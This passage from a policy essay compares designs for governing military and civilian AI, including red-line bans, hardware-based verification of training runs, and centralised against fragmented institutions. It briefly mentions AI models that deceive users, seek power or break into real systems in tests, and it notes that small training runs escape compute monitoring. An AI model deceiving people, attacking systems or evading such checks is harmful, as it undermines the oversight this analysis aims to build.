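Both designs above deal mainly with finished products, but many of a product's strengths and weaknesses come from the model it is built on. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, stresses that companies make the choices that shape military AI long before anyone deploys it. A third design would therefore place the same duties on developers of general-purpose models before the first sale, whether the customer is civilian or military.

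Boulanin and colleagues provide much of the method for joint governance. They recommend **responsible innovation**, which means looking for a technology's likely harms while developers can still change the design. Developers identify the risks and benefits of their work, estimate the likelihood and size of each, and use the answers to guide or limit what they build. Because the method works for any kind of AI, it suits a model whose future uses are unknown. But a team that looks only for biased results will probably not notice that its model helps people plan attacks.

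The weakness of voluntary effort is that each AI company can gain by releasing its own product first, even though all would benefit if everyone tested carefully. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that governments have to set minimum standards and coordinate them internationally. At private meetings in spring 2025, however, representatives of the largest companies preferred light national rules and doubted that a UN process or agency could react fast enough.

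In 2023 the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct that asks developers of advanced AI to look for risks throughout a system's life cycle, report incidents, and publish what their systems can and can't do. But the code gives little guidance on how to test for a particular danger. Boulanin and colleagues want companies to let approved outsiders test their models with the safety restrictions switched off, and want governments to pay for testing facilities that small firms can use.

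On the military side, UNIDIR and the UN's human rights office are drawing up guidelines for companies. UNIDIR (2026) announced the project at the REAIM summit in Spain in February and was still consulting industry in October. According to UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, the guidelines will cover design, data, testing and support after delivery, and will give governments a clearer idea of what to ask for when they buy. Contributors include Microsoft and Hitachi America, and some others have asked UNIDIR not to name them. Taking part doesn't commit a company to anything.

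Neither project creates a single binding duty for all customers. A law could do so by applying the duty when a model is released instead of when it is used. The EU's rules for general-purpose models come fairly close to this, although it isn't clear that they cover a model built only for armies. Lawmakers would also have to decide which models are powerful enough to justify the cost, and what to do about those that anyone can download and alter.

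In the example, the developer would have the same duties for all three sales. It might discover that its model is bad at recognising small objects in people's hands from above, and warn every firm that builds on it. The warning would help if the fault came from the original model, but the developer could do nothing if it came from the army's own pictures, which perhaps showed hundreds of riflemen and no anglers. Early duties therefore have to be combined with duties at later stages.

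### Two tiers and a central authority

The most ambitious design comes from Viveros Álvarez. She wants binding rules for AI in every domain, divided into two tiers. The first consists of "red lines", which are absolute prohibitions on:

- autonomous weapons and decision-support systems that have no human oversight and use force unpredictably
- generative AI in any safety-critical system
- AI in the research, development, authorisation or use of weapons of mass destruction
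- models that seek power, deceive people, carry out cyberattacks on their own or repeatedly improve themselves
- AI for mass surveillance

Systems outside these prohibitions would fall into the second tier, where technical safeguards and other duties would increase with the risk. A central, independent authority would write the rules and monitor, verify and enforce compliance. Viveros Álvarez also wants the system to include Global South countries, which she considers the most exposed to harm from AI.

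Her essay gives few details of the second tier. It doesn't explain how the authority would judge which systems are riskier, or how it would verify anything. The prohibitions also need definitions. If a model deceived its users once in a thousand tests, for example, the authority would have to decide whether that was too often. The ban on AI in nuclear weapons research would require the consent of governments whose weapons laboratories already have some of the world's most powerful computers.

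Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, supports a shorter list. He thinks the world most urgently needs prohibitions on AI that people couldn't control or contain, and a rule that an AI system's actions must always be traceable to a person, company or state. He would leave bias and ordinary safety to existing human rights and product liability law. This is more realistic because governments would have to agree on much less. But unlike Viveros Álvarez's list, it wouldn't settle how far an army may rely on software to choose targets.

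Under the two-tier regime, the drone tool would have to comply with the prohibitions at each sale. The ban on models that carry out cyberattacks on their own applies to the underlying model, so it could block even the farmers' version, which seems harmless. Several leading models broke into real systems during tests in 2026. If the tool ran on one of them and the authority read the ban literally, farmers would no longer be able to use it to count sheep.

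The army could use its version only if people reviewed the results before anyone fired. Even then, lawyers could argue about whether the model is "generative" and whether finding targets is "safety-critical". If both are true, the army couldn't use the tool at all. The border police could probably search one stretch of river, but filming every border town all day might count as mass surveillance. If the tool passed these tests, the second tier would presumably put light duties on the farmers' version and heavy ones on the other two.

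| Sale | Full separation | Links between regimes | Two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Few duties for the firm; the developer documents the model | The same, and the firm receives warnings from military users | The model must not break a prohibition; light duties |
| Army | Contract terms and humanitarian law | The same, and the army reports serious faults to the civilian regulator | Human oversight is compulsory; heavy duties; the authority can inspect |
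| Border police | High-risk duties, with much of the file missing | High-risk duties, with a summary of the army's tests | No mass surveillance; heavy duties; the authority already has a file |

*The duties in the last column are partly guesswork, because Viveros Álvarez doesn't specify them.*

The two-tier regime would give the border police the best information, as long as the army let inspectors in. Links would provide some of the same benefit with much less political difficulty. Either arrangement would give someone outside the army a chance to hear about the fishing rods before the police did.

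### What could inspectors learn from chips?

A central authority would need a way to check what armies and companies tell it. Many proposals start with computing hardware, the part of AI that outsiders can most easily observe. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) points out that controls on computing power also affect almost every use of AI, military or civilian.

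Inspectors could use sales records to estimate how many chips a country has, and visit data centres to count them. Chips could also keep tamper-resistant records of how much work they do. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what a cluster has been training. From time to time, each chip would save a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would later show inspectors how it had trained the model, and they would repeat small parts of the process to see whether the fingerprints matched. A developer that had secretly trained something else would struggle to produce a matching record.

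This works best for very large training runs, because smaller ones need so little computing. Training takes about six operations per model weight for each piece of data. Suppose the army's version of the drone tool has a billion weights and the firm trains it on a billion small image patches. Training would then take about 6 × 10^18 operations, which one data-centre chip running at 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about four hours.

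The same chip would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the withdrawn American rule on model weights, so a developer might use 10,000 chips for nine and a half months. Inspectors have a good chance of noticing that project, but almost no chance of noticing one chip working for an afternoon. They could therefore learn that the developer had trained its general-purpose model but miss the step that turned it into a military tool.

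Using a finished model leaves even less evidence of its purpose. The chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether the picture shows sheep or soldiers. The army could also run its version on a laptop or on the drone itself rather than in a data centre.

Hardware checks could still support some of the rules in the two-tier regime. If the authority had approved a particular version of the border tool, a fingerprint could confirm that the police were running that version. Inspectors could also look for enormous undeclared training runs, which might produce a model with prohibited abilities. They would have to search everywhere, because finding nothing in one data centre doesn't rule out chips hidden elsewhere. And as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, any fixed threshold will miss more of them.

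Even with hardware checks, inspectors would still need an army's secret records to establish military use. The checks are better suited to enforcing a rule about which models may exist than one about who may use them for war.

### One central body or many?

Viveros Álvarez's proposed authority would be highly centralised, while the other designs could work through many institutions. Cihon, Maas and Kemp studied this choice using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree, with the World Trade Organization (WTO) near the centralised end and environmental treaties near the decentralised end.

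One advantage of a central body is that it can have enough power to influence other agreements. Governments negotiating environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules. Without a central authority, separate agreements can work against each other. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to HFCs, chemicals that are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments didn't correct this until they amended the protocol in 2016. Military and civilian AI rules could conflict similarly, for instance if a privacy regulator told the drone firm to delete pictures that the army needed to investigate a mistaken strike.

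A central body is also easier for small countries and campaign groups to take part in. They can't send experts to dozens of meetings, and machine learning experts are scarce.

But central bodies take a long time to create. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent, while the trade talks that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to agree to a cut of 38 percent. Once created, a central body may adapt badly to change, and companies need to lobby only one institution. If it fails, the governance of everything it covers fails too. Having many institutions doesn't fully protect against lobbying, though, because the richest countries and companies can afford to attend every meeting.

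Governments also have to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left anyway. This choice would probably be hardest for a body covering both military and civilian AI, since a country that objected only to the military rules could stay out altogether.

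Cihon and colleagues find that two other considerations could favour either a single institution or separate ones. First, a country that dislikes one forum can move to a weaker one, but campaigners can also leave a deadlocked forum, as they did to get landmines banned. Second, separate institutions sometimes learn to cooperate on their own. Many smaller trade agreements came together in the WTO, although this took decades.

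They concluded that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of tasks could be better than many separate ones, but that a bad one that nobody can reform would be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommended watching whether the existing institutions contradict one another, and whether they cooperate and fill gaps without being told to.

Later research is fairly discouraging. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of more than a hundred institutions that deal with AI, which found that they have no clear hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe, and mostly don't specialise in different tasks. The paper is about WAICO, which China proposed in 2025, and draws on the idea that dissatisfied governments often build new institutions to challenge existing rules. An attempt to centralise governance could therefore produce two rival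 centres.

Several scholars still prefer strengthening the present mix of UN bodies, standards organisations, summits and smaller groups to creating a new agency. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarises their argument that this is more realistic. Countries would join different arrangements, much as climate policy depends on many institutions at once, and non-binding commitments might lead to treaties.

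Joint governance could also divide the work by function. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes four kinds of institution: a commission to build scientific agreement, an agency to set and enforce rules, a partnership to spread useful technology, and a joint project for safety research. New or existing organisations could fill these roles. This suggests that governments could centralise some tasks for military and civilian AI and not others. A single office for incident reports makes sense because whoever discovers a fault often doesn't know who else uses the same model. There is less reason to have one office decide when soldiers and police officers may act on the model's output.

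*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) questions whether institutional design matters as much as this debate implies. It argues that overlapping institutions can govern commercial AI, but that strategic AI develops within rival blocs, such as NATO and China. On this view, a regime that covers both kinds of AI faces obstacles that better design can't remove. This is a serious objection to a world authority, but not to joint rules within one country.

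Reviewing a 2025 book by Maas, who still resists any single blueprint, Chesterman asks who would build the new institutions. He objects that Maas often writes about what "we" should do, when governments and a few companies with different interests hold the power to act. In 2024, the UN estimated that only seven countries took part in all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and that more than a hundred took part in none. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the source of that estimate, believes that major new institutions usually follow a catastrophe, as the UN followed the Second World War, though he accepts that the Montreal Protocol was an exception.

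Recent events support his doubts. In September 2026, 21 countries called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems, but neither the United States nor China was among them (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). Just Security expects that a single forum would be hard to achieve even for military AI alone, because many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

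If those 21 countries created a strict authority by themselves, it could inspect the border police's copy of the drone tool and the small firm that made the tool, but it would have no right to inspect an American or Chinese company that developed the underlying model, or either country's army. If they weakened the authority until the United States and China agreed to join, it might lose the power to inspect anyone.
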